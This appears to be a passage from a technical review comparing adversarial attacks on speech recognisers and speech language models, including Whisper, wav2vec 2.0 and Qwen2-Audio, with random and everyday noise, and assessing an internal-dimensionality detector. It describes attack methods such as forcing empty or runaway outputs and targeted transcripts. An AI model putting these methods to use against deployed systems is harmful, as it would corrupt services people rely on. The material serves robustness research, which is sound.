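Comparing rows of the table with different ε shows that the attack does far more damage than noise even when the noise has more energy. Noise at ε = 0.02 has an RMS amplitude of 0.0115. The RMS amplitude of PGD at ε = 0.005 is unknown but cannot exceed 0.005, so the noise has at least 7.3 dB more energy. Yet Whisper's WER is 6.14% under the noise and 76.78% under the attack. For wav2vec 2.0, the rates are 5.23% and 17.38%.

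The same comparison answers the objection about PESQ and STOI. Noise at ε = 0.01 has a PESQ of 2.23, clearly worse than the 2.85 for PGD at ε = 0.005 on Whisper, and the STOI scores are almost equal (0.983 and 0.982). Yet Whisper gets only 5.60% of words wrong with the noise. Finding how much more noise would match the attack's damage is a separate measurement, and five limits give only a rough estimate.

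### A check with equal energy on older recognisers

The fast gradient sign method, the one-step attack that Carlini and Wagner tried on DeepSpeech, avoids the energy problem. It sets every sample of δ to +ε or −ε, so the RMS amplitude of δ is ε. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of ε has the same RMS amplitude, but some of its samples exceed the attack's peak.

Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems*, tested random noise and adversarial attacks on 100 LibriSpeech recordings. They added Gaussian noise as a defence, but the error rate on clean speech with that noise also serves as a control. They tested DeepSpeech 2, a CTC model, and Espresso, an encoder-decoder Transformer, along with versions of both trained on noisy speech. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, and both attacks below have a peak limit of 0.01.

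| Recogniser | Clean WER | With Gaussian noise | One-step attack | PGD, 7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech 2 | 10.9% | 20.9% | 77.9% | 97.5% |
| DeepSpeech 2, trained with noise | 13.2% | 14.7% | 69.5% | 87.5% |
| Espresso | 4.4% | 11.9% | 65.3% | 22.6% |
| Espresso, trained with noise | 5.6% | 5.6% | 25.4% | 18.1% |

Optimisation again causes most of the damage, but noise matters much more than it did for Prescott and colleagues. It accounts for 15% of the damage the one-step attack did to DeepSpeech 2 and 12% of the damage to Espresso. Żelasko and colleagues describe these basic systems as hardly robust to noise, since the training recordings were mostly good. Speech level may also contribute to the difference, because Prescott and colleagues scaled every recording up to a peak of 1, which makes noise of a fixed amplitude relatively quieter.

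Training with noise removes most of that share. Espresso's error rate is then 5.6% with or without the noise, while the one-step attack still raises it by nearly 20 points. With so few recordings, a difference of a point or two could be chance, but the attack's effect is much larger.

Oddly, seven steps of PGD did much less harm to the basic Espresso model than one step, and noise alone could account for 41% of that harm. Żelasko and colleagues aimed each attack at a random phrase instead of directly away from the correct transcript, and they suspected that label smoothing, which trains a model towards less confident answers, was protecting Espresso. When they retrained it without label smoothing, PGD raised the error rate to 58.6%. A poorly optimised attack can therefore inflate the share of damage attributed to perturbation size.

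Loud Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1, was enough to raise the WER of both basic systems to at least 70%, while both attacks at a peak limit of 0.1 raised it to about 100%. Subtracting the noise WER from the attack WER shows little about the effect of optimisation at this level, because the noise alone leaves few correct words to spoil.

### Spectrum and timing

Raising the noise level can match the total energy of an optimised perturbation, but not how that energy is distributed. Uniform noise is white, so it has the same average energy at every frequency. An optimised perturbation can concentrate its energy on frequencies that matter to the recogniser and at particular moments in the speech.

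Attackers sometimes choose a perturbation's spectrum deliberately. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) keeps its perturbations out of the lowest and highest frequencies, and finds that they lower PESQ scores less than random noise of equal energy does. Perturbations with the same energy can therefore differ considerably in how much they degrade speech quality, separately from any effect on the recogniser.

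The results of Prescott and colleagues limit how much a simple imbalance of this kind could explain. Even if the attack at ε = 0.005 put all its energy into one quarter of the frequency range, white noise at ε = 0.02 would still be slightly stronger within that quarter. Only a quarter of the noise's energy falls there, which is a reduction of 6 dB, but its total energy is at least 7.3 dB above the attack's.

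The timing of the energy alone is an even less promising explanation. The peak limit applies to every sample, so an attacker cannot exceed it on a difficult consonant by using less energy in pauses. In any 20-millisecond stretch, noise at ε = 0.02 will almost certainly have more energy than an attack limited to 0.005.

The attack's energy could still be concentrated in much narrower frequency bands. Within a 100 Hz band around its frequency, a pure tone with a peak of 0.005 is about 9 dB stronger than noise at ε = 0.02. Perhaps the attack consists largely of short tones that mask important features of the speech. Such tones would still be structured, but someone could imitate them without access to the model's gradients. A comparison with white noise cannot distinguish them from a pattern that exploits details of one network. A better control would preserve the attack's spectrum and scramble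 the rest, or apply the perturbation computed for one recording to a different one.

### Perturbations that are not fitted to the recording

Universal perturbations remove part of the timing problem, because the attacker fixes the sound before knowing which words it will accompany. Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2019) made an early comparison between such a perturbation and uniform noise in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems*. They attacked Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech using 5,000 Common Voice recordings of volunteers reading aloud.

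Their algorithm goes through the recordings one at a time. If the current perturbation does not change a recording's transcript enough, the algorithm takes gradient steps that raise the CTC loss, adds the result to the perturbation, and clips the sum to the peak limit. The finished perturbation lasts about nine seconds, and they cut it or pad it with silence to fit each new recording. An attack succeeds if the character error rate between the transcripts before and after adding the perturbation exceeds 50%, so it can succeed even on a recording that DeepSpeech already transcribed badly.

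On unseen recordings, the perturbation succeeded 56.1% of the time at a peak limit of 100 on the 16-bit audio scale, where the largest possible sample is 32,767. Its peak was then about 42 dB below that of the speech. The success rate rose to 80.5% at a limit of 200 and 89.1% at 300, then fell to 88.2% at 400. Neekhara and colleagues also plotted success rates for uniform noise with the same peak and reported that they were substantially lower.

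To illustrate the gap, the paper's text gives the universal perturbation a success rate of 65% at a limit of 100, but its results table lists 57.5% on the training recordings and 56.1% on the test recordings. This discrepancy hardly changes the conclusion that noise is less effective, but it makes the paper a poor source for the exact size of the difference. The perturbation could also have had up to 4.8 dB more energy than the noise.

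The comparison shows that some sounds are much more harmful than white noise at the same peak, but it does not show why. Neekhara and colleagues take it as support for the idea that universal perturbations exploit related decision boundaries around different inputs. However, a sound could also disturb many recordings because, unlike white noise, it shares a spectrum with speech.

A success threshold also doesn't show how much of the speech is still transcribed correctly. *Exploring Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations to End-to-end ASR Models* (2021) re-implemented an untargeted universal attack on LibriSpeech and found that the output often preserved some of the true text despite a high word error rate.

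An attacker can add sound without overlapping the speech. *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* puts a universal snippet of up to 0.64 seconds before each recording and uses random snippets as the baseline. The snippet is optimised to make Whisper produce its end token immediately, which leaves the transcript empty. With a peak limit of 0.005, a snippet optimised on the small English model produced empty transcripts for 94.8% of recordings on that model. The same snippet, with identical energy, spectrum and timing, never did so on the tiny English model. The snippet cannot mask the words because it ends before the speech begins, and a general effect of its loudness should have appeared in both models.

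### Speech language models

Researchers have recently run noise controls on speech language models, which respond to speech as a chatbot would, often by feeding a speech encoder's output into a large language model. In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025) asked one such model, Qwen2-Audio, to transcribe 2,000 four-second clips from LibriSpeech. They optimised a single perturbation on 100 other clips to move the encoder's output as far as possible from its value on clean speech. As a control, they added uniform noise of "comparable" magnitude.

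| Peak limit ε | Added sound | WER against the model's clean transcript | Outputs with unusually high perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Noise | 21% | 5.65% |
| 0.01 | Optimised | 28% | 15.45% |
| 0.1 | Noise | 21% | 17.15% |
| 0.1 | Optimised | 55% | 62.75% |

Perplexity is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to its own output. The last column gives the percentage of outputs whose perplexity exceeds that of 99% of the clean outputs, so clean speech would score 1%.

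Noise probably does less of the damage here than the three quarters it appears to do at ε = 0.01, because the error rate was the same when the noise limit was ten times higher. If noise were causing most of the errors, raising the limit should have produced more of them. Qwen2-Audio also words its answers inconsistently. In one example it introduced the clean transcript with "The transcript is", but wrote "The transcript in English is" when noise was present. The two extra words count as errors, which raises the error rate substantially in a clip of only a few words. Sadasivan and colleagues compare each output with the model's own clean answer, so a difference in phrasing can raise WER even if the model transcribed every spoken word correctly.

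The results also vary greatly between clips. At ε = 0.01, the standard deviations exceed 100 percentage points, and the 7-point difference between noise and attack is only about twice its standard error if the two sets of results are treated as independent. At ε = 0.1, the difference is 34 points, about eight times its standard error. This is good evidence that optimisation adds to the harm at the larger limit, but there is only weak evidence at the smaller one. Perplexity differs between noise and attack at both limits, and it also suggests that louder noise has some effect that WER does not capture.

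Cheng and colleagues used the control for a different kind of failure, in which they tried to make three speech language models continue generating output until they reached a limit of 1,024 tokens. At a peak limit of only 0.0001, PGD succeeded on 83% to 87% of recordings, depending on the model, while random noise never did. The smallest model's average response was 198 tokens on clean speech, 206 with noise and 942 under attack. They do not state how they drew the noise or how loud it was, which weakens the comparison. One would also not expect ordinary noise to produce such a specific outcome, just as it would not produce a chosen sentence.

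Their tests of the attack's components are more informative, because they compare optimised perturbations under one peak limit. Removing the part of the objective that makes the end token less likely reduced success from 84% to 12%. The perturbation was still optimised, but no longer to suppress the token that ends the response. Another variant let the attack perturb pauses as well as speech. This gave it more samples to change, but success remained at 84% and the average response was slightly shorter.

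## Everyday noise and attacks at the same energy

White noise is a weak control because it contains nothing that resembles speech. An attack might do more harm than white noise merely because it has some structure that a recogniser could transcribe as words. A second person's voice also has that kind of structure, but it isn't computed from a network's gradients. If a voice does as much harm as an attack of equal energy, the harm doesn't require optimisation.

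To compare everyday noise with attacks, an experimenter scales each added sound to the same signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). At 0 dB, for example, each added sound has as much energy as the speech. Total energy then cannot explain any difference in how much the sounds disrupt recognition, although they still differ in peak level, spectrum and timing.

Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues made this comparison on 918 LibriSpeech recordings of 5 to 10 seconds, from 40 speakers. They used every recording in every condition, so no condition had easier sentences. The everyday sounds were Gaussian noise, babble (many voices at once) and a single competing talker who spoke throughout. They tested wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM, a network of similar design whose initial training also included simulated overlapping voices. Both recognisers use CTC and got 4% of words wrong on clean speech.

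They also ran two 300-step PGD attacks. PGD-CTC raises the CTC loss, and PGD-MSE (mean squared error) targets the network's internal representation instead of the transcript. The table gives the rise in WER in percentage points. The figures for everyday sounds are the same for both recognisers.

| SNR | Gaussian noise | Babble | Talker | WavLM, PGD-CTC | WavLM, PGD-MSE | wav2vec 2.0, PGD-CTC | wav2vec 2.0, PGD-MSE |
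|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 dB | 4 | 72 | 100 | 84 | 94 | 76 | 96 |
| 10 dB | 4 | 11 | 46 | 46 | 83 | 23 | 90 |
| 20 dB | 1 | 1 | 10 | 20 | 47 | 5 | 51 |
| 30 dB | 0 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 14 | 2 | 10 |
| 40 dB | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

### What a second voice does

At 20 dB, the talker adds 10 points to WavLM's error rate, while PGD-CTC adds 20 and PGD-MSE adds 47. With the talker as the control, energy and speech-like structure together account for half of the damage from PGD-CTC and about a fifth of that from PGD-MSE. With babble as the control, they account for only 5% and 2%.

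At 0 dB, the talker does slightly more harm than either attack and babble does somewhat less, so severe failure clearly doesn't require an optimiser. But the ranking of the sounds means little at this level, because few correct words are left to lose and the scores depend heavily on how many extra words the recogniser inserts.

Counting the talker's effect as damage is also a problem, because when two people speak equally loudly, nothing in the recording marks which of them the recogniser should transcribe. A recogniser that transcribed the second voice perfectly would score as a complete failure. Real recognisers do mix voices, as *CPT-Boosted Wav2vec2.0* (2024) found when Whisper, in a noisy classroom, often interleaved the main speaker's words with those of children in the background.

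*Robust Self-Supervised Audio-Visual Speech Recognition* (2022) reports that adding video of the speaker to the sound cuts a recogniser's errors in noise by over 70%. Part of the benefit may come from identifying which voice to transcribe, though lip movements also help to recover words masked by noise.

Babble and the talker both have most of their energy at speech frequencies, but babble contains few recognisable words. At 10 dB, babble adds 11 points and the talker adds 46. Recognisable speech therefore seems to do more harm than energy at speech frequencies alone.

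Babble puts much less of its energy than white noise into frequencies the recogniser ignores, yet at 20 dB it still adds only 1 point. This partly addresses the concern that white noise is a weak control. An attack that adds 47 points must do more than cover the speech band, but it could still consist of short tones at sensitive frequencies, which neither babble nor a talker would reproduce.

Other experiments also show that the kind of noise matters as much as its level. *Wav2code* (2023) tested a recogniser trained on noisy speech and found a WER of 36.3% in babble at 5 dB, compared with 22.7% in café noise. Even at 15 dB, babble gave 23.3%, so switching from café noise to babble had about the same effect as making the café noise 10 dB louder.

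Some everyday noise does little harm even at 0 dB. In *Real Time Speech Enhancement in the Waveform Domain* (2020), recorded noise raised the WER of a LibriSpeech recogniser from 2.1% to 5.2% at 20 dB and to 12.0% at 0 dB. The rise of about 10 points at 0 dB is much smaller than the 72 and 100 points for babble and the talker, though the comparison is rough because the recogniser is different. Someone who compared an attack only with noise of this sort would conclude that energy hardly matters.

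### Whether the attacks were strong enough

At 20 dB, PGD-CTC adds 5 points on wav2vec 2.0, half as many as the talker does. This is strange because, taken literally, it means an ordinary voice did more harm than a perturbation computed from the recogniser's own gradients.

A weak attack is a more likely explanation. Shah, Solans and colleagues (2024) attacked the same version of wav2vec 2.0 on LibriSpeech for *Speech Robust Bench*, a benchmark of 114 difficult listening conditions. They also used PGD to raise the recogniser's training loss under an energy limit, and their attack added an average of 53.6 points across 10, 20, 30 and 40 dB. The table's corresponding averages are 8 points for PGD-CTC and 38 for PGD-MSE. The two groups used different selections of recordings, but that could hardly produce the sevenfold difference from PGD-CTC.

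PGD-MSE does more harm than PGD-CTC, which is also odd because only PGD-CTC uses the transcript. One possible reason is that an attacker can keep raising the CTC loss on words that are already wrong, which adds no new errors. PGD-MSE disrupts the whole representation, which may spread the damage over more words. These attack figures are also minimum estimates.

### Gaussian noise that was quieter than its label

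Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues capped Gaussian noise at a standard deviation of 0.01, so in most recordings it was too quiet to reach 0 or 10 dB. They describe the noise as having a low impact throughout, and the table shows almost no harm even at 0 dB, but the results don't support that conclusion at those two levels.

With this cap, the actual SNR was about

max(s, 20 · log10(RMS amplitude of the speech / 0.01)),

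where s is the SNR on the label. For speech with an RMS amplitude of 0.05, this gives 14 dB at both the 0 dB and the 10 dB labels. An attack at the 0 dB label would have 25 times as much energy as the noise.

The results support this. Going from 10 dB to 0 dB should multiply the noise energy by ten, but the error rate rises by 4 points in both rows, and the measured disturbance inside each network is almost identical. The disturbance shrinks at 20 dB, which suggests that the energy budget had begun to limit the noise by then. In most recordings, the noise in the first two rows was probably between 10 and 20 dB.

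Noise this faint is a mild test. *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* adds Gaussian noise with standard deviations of 0.01 and 0.02 as part of a defence. At 20 dB and above, the noise is at or near its intended level, so comparing 1 point with 47 at 20 dB is still reasonably fair.

Shah and colleagues scaled their Gaussian noise to the exact SNR. The table gives the average rise in WER on LibriSpeech, in percentage points, for three of their recognisers. The averages cover 0 to 30 dB for noise and 10 to 40 dB for attacks.

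| Recogniser | Environmental noise | Gaussian noise | Universal perturbation | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 base | 18.9 | 36.4 | 29.5 | 53.6 |
| Whisper base | 6.6 | 11.0 | 2.6 | 96.7 |
| Whisper large-v2 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 3.4 | 43.6 |

For wav2vec 2.0, the capped Gaussian noise adds an average of 2 points over the same four labels, compared with 36.4 here. The exact value of the latter is uncertain because the noise column is labelled as adjusted for difficulty, but at least one entry in the same table matches an unadjusted figure in the text. Such an adjustment could not account for so large a difference.

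Properly scaled Gaussian noise also appears more harmful than environmental noise, which reverses the impression that unstructured noise is the most benign. However, the benchmark's main text gives the environmental noise level as 10 to 40 dB, while its list of settings gives 0 to 30 dB. If the main text is right, part of the difference in harm is due to the noise level.

PGD does more damage than Gaussian noise to all three recognisers, even though the attack averages leave out 0 dB, where noise does the most harm. The gap is very large for Whisper but much smaller for wav2vec 2.0, because loud Gaussian noise also badly degrades that recogniser. The universal perturbation does less damage than Gaussian noise in every row, but it had 10 dB less energy on average, so this doesn't show that it is weaker at equal energy. Still, optimising over other people's recordings is plainly much less effective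 than optimising for the recording under attack.

### Identical results for two different recognisers

Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues report the same rise in WER for WavLM and wav2vec 2.0 in all 15 combinations of everyday sound and SNR. Several of these rises are zero or close to it, where agreement is unremarkable. But WER supposedly rose for both recognisers by exactly 72 and 11 points in babble, and by 100, 46 and 10 points with the talker.

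Two different networks would be very unlikely to produce such similar results. The tested version of WavLM learned to transcribe from 100 hours of labelled speech, while the version of wav2vec 2.0 used 960 hours. Only WavLM was trained on overlapping voices. Babble at 0 dB also causes about twice as large an internal shift in wav2vec 2.0 as in WavLM.

In other studies, networks of this type differed in how they reacted to noise. *Joint Learning using Mixture-of-Expert-Based Representation for Speech Enhancement and Robust Emotion Recognition* (2025) trained identical emotion classifiers on top of several speech networks and tested them in noise. At 0 dB, WavLM's F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy with a maximum of 1, was 0.410, compared with 0.311 for wav2vec 2.0. WavLM also scored higher at the other three noise levels. *Analyzing Robustness of End-to-End Neural Models for Automatic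 Speech Recognition* (2022) found HuBERT, another network of the same family, more robust than wav2vec 2.0 on LibriSpeech with simulated noise.

Someone may have copied one recogniser's results into both halves of the table, or scored both sets of recordings with the same recogniser. If the numbers belong to wav2vec 2.0, a competing talker probably affects WavLM less than the table indicates, and the gap between talker and attack at 20 dB is wider. If they belong to WavLM, which shows the clearest contrast with the attacks, its figures are correct and those for wav2vec 2.0 are missing. The main finding for WavLM holds either way, unless its true rise with the talker was several times larger than the printed one. The table can't show how the two recognisers differ in everyday noise.

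### How the sounds disturb the network internally

Because error rates measure only the recogniser's output, Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues also examined the 12 Transformer layers inside each network. They treated the layers' vectors of 768 numbers as points in space, and asked how the points are arranged relative to one another and whether an attack changes that arrangement differently from noise.

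Their measure is local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which estimates how many directions the points spread out in around a given point. Doubling the radius of a circle on a flat sheet quadruples the number of points inside it, while doubling the radius of a sphere in a solid block multiplies the number by eight. This growth rate gives the dimension (two or three here), even if the sheet or block sits inside a 768-dimensional space.

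The standard estimator uses the distances r₁ to r_k from one point to its k nearest neighbours, in increasing order:

LID = −[ (1/k) · Σ ln(r_i / r_k) ]⁻¹.

Suppose the four nearest neighbours are at distances 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1. The average logarithm of the distances is −0.289 and the LID is about 3.5. If the distances are instead 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 1, the average is −0.095 and the LID is about 10.5. Neighbours bunch together at the outer edge when there are many directions to spread in, so bunched distances mean a high LID.

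Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues pooled the points from all 918 recordings, roughly 230,000 to 460,000 per condition, and estimated the LID of each layer. A rise relative to clean speech means the points have become less compactly arranged. *Local Intrinsic Dimensionality Signals Adversarial Perturbations* (2021) gives this use of the measure some theoretical support. It derives bounds that link LID to the effect of a perturbation on a point's neighbourhood, provided that LID changes smoothly from one location to the next.

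All the sounds raised LID when they were loud, so a high LID is not unique to attacks. In WavLM at 0 dB, the overall shift was 16.0 for PGD-MSE, 10.5 for PGD-CTC, 4.6 for the talker and 3.5 for babble.

As the sounds get quieter, the layers return towards their clean values under everyday noise, especially the later ones, but the early layers more often stay displaced under attacks. At 40 dB, the overall shift in WavLM is 1.4 for PGD-CTC, 1.7 for PGD-MSE and below 0.5 for all the everyday sounds. The attacks raise WER by only 3 or 4 points at this level, so the network's layers are still clearly shifted when the transcript is nearly normal.

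The evidence for wav2vec 2.0 is mixed. PGD-MSE behaves much as it does on WavLM, but PGD-CTC shifts LID by only 0.27 at 30 dB, compared with 0.60 for babble and 0.96 for the talker. At 40 dB, the PGD-CTC shift is zero.

Some of this may depend on k, the number of neighbours, which the researchers chose separately for each condition, favouring values that gave nearly the largest shift. With k fixed at 50, PGD-CTC on wav2vec 2.0 has a shift of 0.55 at 40 dB, higher than babble (0.35) and the talker (0.39). The order of the sounds can therefore change with k even when the recordings stay the same.

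PGD-MSE is also a somewhat circular test, because internal disturbance is what it maximises. PGD-CTC targets only the transcript, so its lasting effect on WavLM is better evidence that attacks on transcripts disturb a network in an unusual way. Its results on wav2vec 2.0 are the main reason to doubt that this holds generally.

### Telling an attack from noise

To see whether the differences could reveal an attack, Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues trained simple classifiers to separate attacked recordings from those with Gaussian noise, babble or a talker at the same SNR. Each classifier used 12 numbers per recording, the LID of each layer. They trained one for each combination of recogniser, attack and SNR, and tested it only on sentences it had not seen in training.

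The table gives the AUROC, the chance that the classifier ranks a random attacked recording above a random one with everyday noise. Guessing would score 0.5. The percentage in brackets is the share of attacks that succeeded. An attack counts as successful if it raised WER by at least 20 points, to 30% or more.

| SNR | WavLM, PGD-CTC | WavLM, PGD-MSE | wav2vec 2.0, PGD-CTC | wav2vec 2.0, PGD-MSE |
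|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 dB | 1.00 (100%) | 1.00 (100%) | 1.00 (100%) | 1.00 (100%) |
| 10 dB | 1.00 (80%) | 1.00 (99%) | 1.00 (100%) | 0.97 (33%) |
| 20 dB | 0.97 (28%) | 1.00 (73%) | 1.00 (78%) | 0.85 (2%) |
| 30 dB | 0.92 (4%) | 1.00 (18%) | 0.99 (10%) | 0.80 (0%) |
| 40 dB | 0.87 (1%) | 0.98 (3%) | 0.94 (0%) | 0.78 (0%) |

The success rates reported for wav2vec 2.0 are inconsistent with its error rates. PGD-CTC supposedly succeeded on 78% of recordings at 20 dB. Each success adds at least 20 points to a recording's error rate, so the successes alone would raise the average by at least 15.6 points. The other recordings could lower it by at most 4 points, the error rate on clean speech. The average should therefore rise by at least 11.6 points, but the reported rise is 5.

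PGD-MSE has the reverse problem. It supposedly succeeded on 2% of recordings at 20 dB while raising the average WER by 51 points. An unsuccessful attack adds less than 30 points, so the few successes would have to add about 1,000 points each to produce that average.

Swapping the labels of the two wav2vec 2.0 attacks in either table removes both contradictions, but it is hard to tell which table is wrong. The separate check with a fixed number of neighbours shows the larger internal shift for PGD-MSE at 40 dB, which fits the labels in the error table. However, the strong CTC attack that Shah and colleagues ran on the same recogniser would fit better if the error table's labels were swapped. In that case, PGD-MSE did less harm than a talker at 20 dB.

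The WavLM columns have no such conflict, and the classifier works well there, but it is less useful as a practical alarm. To catch 95% of PGD-CTC attacks on WavLM, it would wrongly flag 20% of the recordings with everyday noise at 20 dB and 60% at 40 dB. It also had the advantage of training on the same attack at the same SNR as in the test, and nobody tested it against an adaptive attack that keeps LID low while changing the transcript.

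High detection scores don't explain why the recogniser makes mistakes. At 30 dB, the classifier separates PGD-CTC attacks on WavLM from noise with an AUROC of 0.92, although only 4% of the attacks succeed. The attacks leave an internal trace in many recordings that the recogniser still transcribes well. Conversely, the talker at 0 dB ruins the transcript but produces less than a third of the internal shift that PGD-MSE does.

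LID and WER tend to rise together, but both also rise with the energy of the added sound, which could produce the correlation even if neither affected the other. Testing for causation would require intervening in the network, for example by replacing the early-layer values of an attacked recording with those of the clean one and checking whether this restores the correct words. The capped Gaussian noise makes the classifier's task easier at 0 and 10 dB, because it supplies a third of the everyday recordings and is much quieter than the attacks it is compared with.

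## How much louder noise must be to do the same damage

A graph of word error rate (WER) against perturbation size has one curve for noise and another for an attack. The vertical distance between them, at one signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), is the extra damage from optimisation. One can also choose an error rate and measure the horizontal distance, which is the equal-damage gap:

gap at error rate w = (SNR at which the attack causes w) − (SNR at which noise causes w).

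Suppose noise causes a WER of 30% at an SNR of 5 dB, and an attack causes the same WER at 35 dB. The noise is then 30 dB louder than the attack, with about 32 times the amplitude and 1,000 times the energy.

Noise as quiet as a typical attack causes hardly any errors, so comparing the two at equal size doesn't show how loud noise must be to do the same damage. The gap measures this directly, as the difference in loudness between the noise and the attack at the same error rate. Because it compares them at a single error rate, it doesn't assume that a point of WER means the same at 10% as at 90%. However, the experimenter has to make the noise loud enough to match the attack's error rate, and few have done so.

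### White noise and attacks on Whisper

Olivier and Raj made this comparison at Interspeech 2023 for all nine original Whisper models and a SpeechBrain Transformer recogniser trained only on LibriSpeech. Each model transcribed 75 LibriSpeech recordings with white noise at 0 dB and under 200-step PGD attacks at 35 and 40 dB. The gaps in the last column are estimated from a straight line through the attack's WERs at 35 and 40 dB.

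| Model | White noise, 0 dB | PGD, 35 dB | PGD, 40 dB | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper tiny.en | 89.6% | 99.0% | 87.8% | 39 dB |
| Whisper base.en | 64.7% | 92.8% | 81.7% | 48 dB |
| Whisper small.en | 46.1% | 67.2% | 53.9% | 43 dB |
| Whisper medium.en | 40.3% | 52.9% | 39.3% | 40 dB |
| Whisper tiny | 93.2% | 103% | 96.1% | 42 dB |
| Whisper base | 77.9% | 90.3% | 80.4% | 41 dB |
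| Whisper small | 52.0% | 75.4% | 61.5% | 43 dB |
| Whisper medium | 36.5% | 49.5% | 38.9% | 41 dB |
| Whisper large | 32.6% | 45.3% | 34.1% | 41 dB |
| SpeechBrain | 89.1% | 75.9% | 63.2% | 30 dB |

Whisper large gets 32.6% of words wrong in noise at 0 dB and 34.1% under attack at 40 dB, so noise needs 100 times the amplitude of the attack to do about the same damage. Seven of the nine Whisper models make more errors under attack at 40 dB than in noise at 0 dB, so their gaps exceed 40 dB even without the straight-line assumption. The gaps range from 39 to 48 dB, which is close to what the √d law predicts.

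Each error rate is approximate, since it comes from 75 recordings and has no confidence interval. But the attack's WER on Whisper changes by 1.4 to 2.8 points per decibel, so a WER that was off by 5 points would shift a gap by only 2 to 4 dB.

The SpeechBrain model has the smallest gap because it copes badly with white noise, getting 89.1% of words wrong compared with 52.0% for Whisper small. It doesn't resist attacks any better, since PGD does almost exactly as much damage to both models. Making a recogniser better at handling noise will therefore widen its gap even if attacks become no more effective.

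The paper gives the louder attack's SNR as 30 dB in its list of settings but 35 dB in its results. The 30 dB figure is probably wrong, because a separate test of a defence also uses 35 dB and repeats the same error rates. If 30 dB were correct, the SpeechBrain gap would fall to about 20 dB, but every Whisper gap would still be at least 38 dB.

Olivier and Raj also ran PGD with a peak limit of 0.0015, which they equate with an average SNR of 49 dB. This attack damaged all nine Whisper models more than noise at 0 dB did, which would put every gap above 49 dB. But if the perturbation reaches the limit in every sample, the SNR is 49 dB only for speech with a root-mean-square (RMS) amplitude of 0.42, which is far louder than ordinary recordings. For speech with an RMS amplitude of 0.1, the SNR would be about 36 dB. Unless most samples stayed well inside the limit, the attack was louder than stated,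 so 40 dB is the safer figure.

### A similar gap when there are few errors

The peak-limit experiment by Prescott and colleagues gives another estimate. PGD at ε = 0.0001 produced a WER of 6.75% on Whisper base and 5.77% on wav2vec 2.0. Uniform noise at ε = 0.02, the loudest they tried, produced 6.14% and 5.23%. The attack did slightly more damage with a peak 200 times smaller, so noise must be at least 46 dB louder by peak to do the same damage. The difference is at least 41 dB by energy, because the noise has an RMS amplitude of 0.0115 and the attack's cannot exceed 0.0001.

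These figures are uncertain because all four error rates are within 2 points of the clean-speech rates (5.25% and 3.94%). The noise curve is nearly flat there, so a small error in WER becomes a large error in decibels. Doubling the noise limit from 0.01 to 0.02, a change of 6 dB, raised Whisper's WER by only 0.54 points. For wav2vec 2.0, the difference in WER between attack and noise is also about half a point. The paper's confidence intervals at similar error rates are about ±0.5 points, so this difference could be due to chance. However, both conditions use the same recordings, which makes the comparison more precise than those intervals suggest.

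The experiment can't measure the gap at higher error rates because none of the noise was loud enough to raise Whisper's WER close to the 38% that PGD caused at ε = 0.001. The estimate is still useful because it comes from different attack settings, includes a CTC model, and agrees with the gap of about 40 dB that Olivier and Raj found when the damage was much greater.

### Why the gap is sometimes smaller

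A weak attack needs more energy to do the same harm, so the difference in level between it and equally harmful noise is smaller. Żelasko and colleagues tested a one-step attack at a peak limit of 0.001, which made it 20 dB quieter than their Gaussian noise. DeepSpeech 2 had a WER of 34.6% under the attack and 20.9% under the noise, while Espresso had 10.2% and 11.9%. Interpolating between the limits they tested suggests that noise must be about 34 dB louder than the attack to produce the same WER in DeepSpeech 2, and about 19 dB louder in Espresso. A single gradient step is crude optimisation, so a better attack would probably increase both differences.

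Even PGD can fall well short of the worst perturbation. *Hearing the Unspoken* attacked a three-second stretch of each recording at 20 dB, using a large version of wav2vec 2.0. White noise left the WER within 0.2 points of its clean value of about 2%, and PGD raised it to between 12% and 17%. A trained network reached 35.6% in its best configuration, although it had to produce its perturbation before the speech occurred, using only the preceding second of audio and a language model's prediction of the next words. PGD had access to the whole recording and the correct transcript, and could in principle have found the same perturbation, so any gap between white noise and adversarial perturbations measured with PGD is a minimum.

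The type of noise also matters. In their equal-SNR experiment, Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues tested enough noise levels to estimate the gap for babble and for a competing talker. The estimates below are for WavLM and use linear interpolation between the tested levels.

| SNR of the attack | PGD-MSE, talker | PGD-MSE, babble | PGD-CTC, talker | PGD-CTC, babble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 dB | 11 dB | 20 dB | 8 dB | 17 dB |
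| 20 dB | 10 dB | 16 dB | 3 dB | 11 dB |
| 10 dB | 7 dB | over 10 dB | 0 dB | 6 dB |

A talker needs to be only 10 dB louder than PGD-MSE at 20 dB to do the same damage, which is about 3 times the amplitude, compared with 100 times for white noise. The gap also shrinks as the sounds get louder. The exact values are doubtful because of the duplicated noise results and possibly weak attacks, but the 40 dB gap for white noise clearly doesn't apply to every natural sound.

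*TransferBreaker* suggests that the gap for babble can be larger. Three recognisers fine-tuned for Polish had WERs of 12.9% to 22.6% with babble at an SNR of 15 dB. Under attacks with an SNR of at least 27 dB, their WERs were 84.0% to 86.7%, even though the attackers had computed the attacks on the original public models. The babble was at least 12 dB louder and did far less damage, so the gap must be well above 12 dB.

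### Making the recogniser write a chosen sentence

When the attacker wants a particular sentence, the gap has no finite value, because practically no volume of noise will produce that sentence.

Olivier and Raj ran a targeted attack on 17 recordings. It began with a peak limit of 0.1, or an average SNR of about 15 dB. Each time Whisper produced the target sentence, the attack multiplied the limit by 0.7, up to eight times. The standard Carlini–Wagner method worked poorly because the first token of Whisper's output was especially hard to change, so they doubled that token's weight in the loss.

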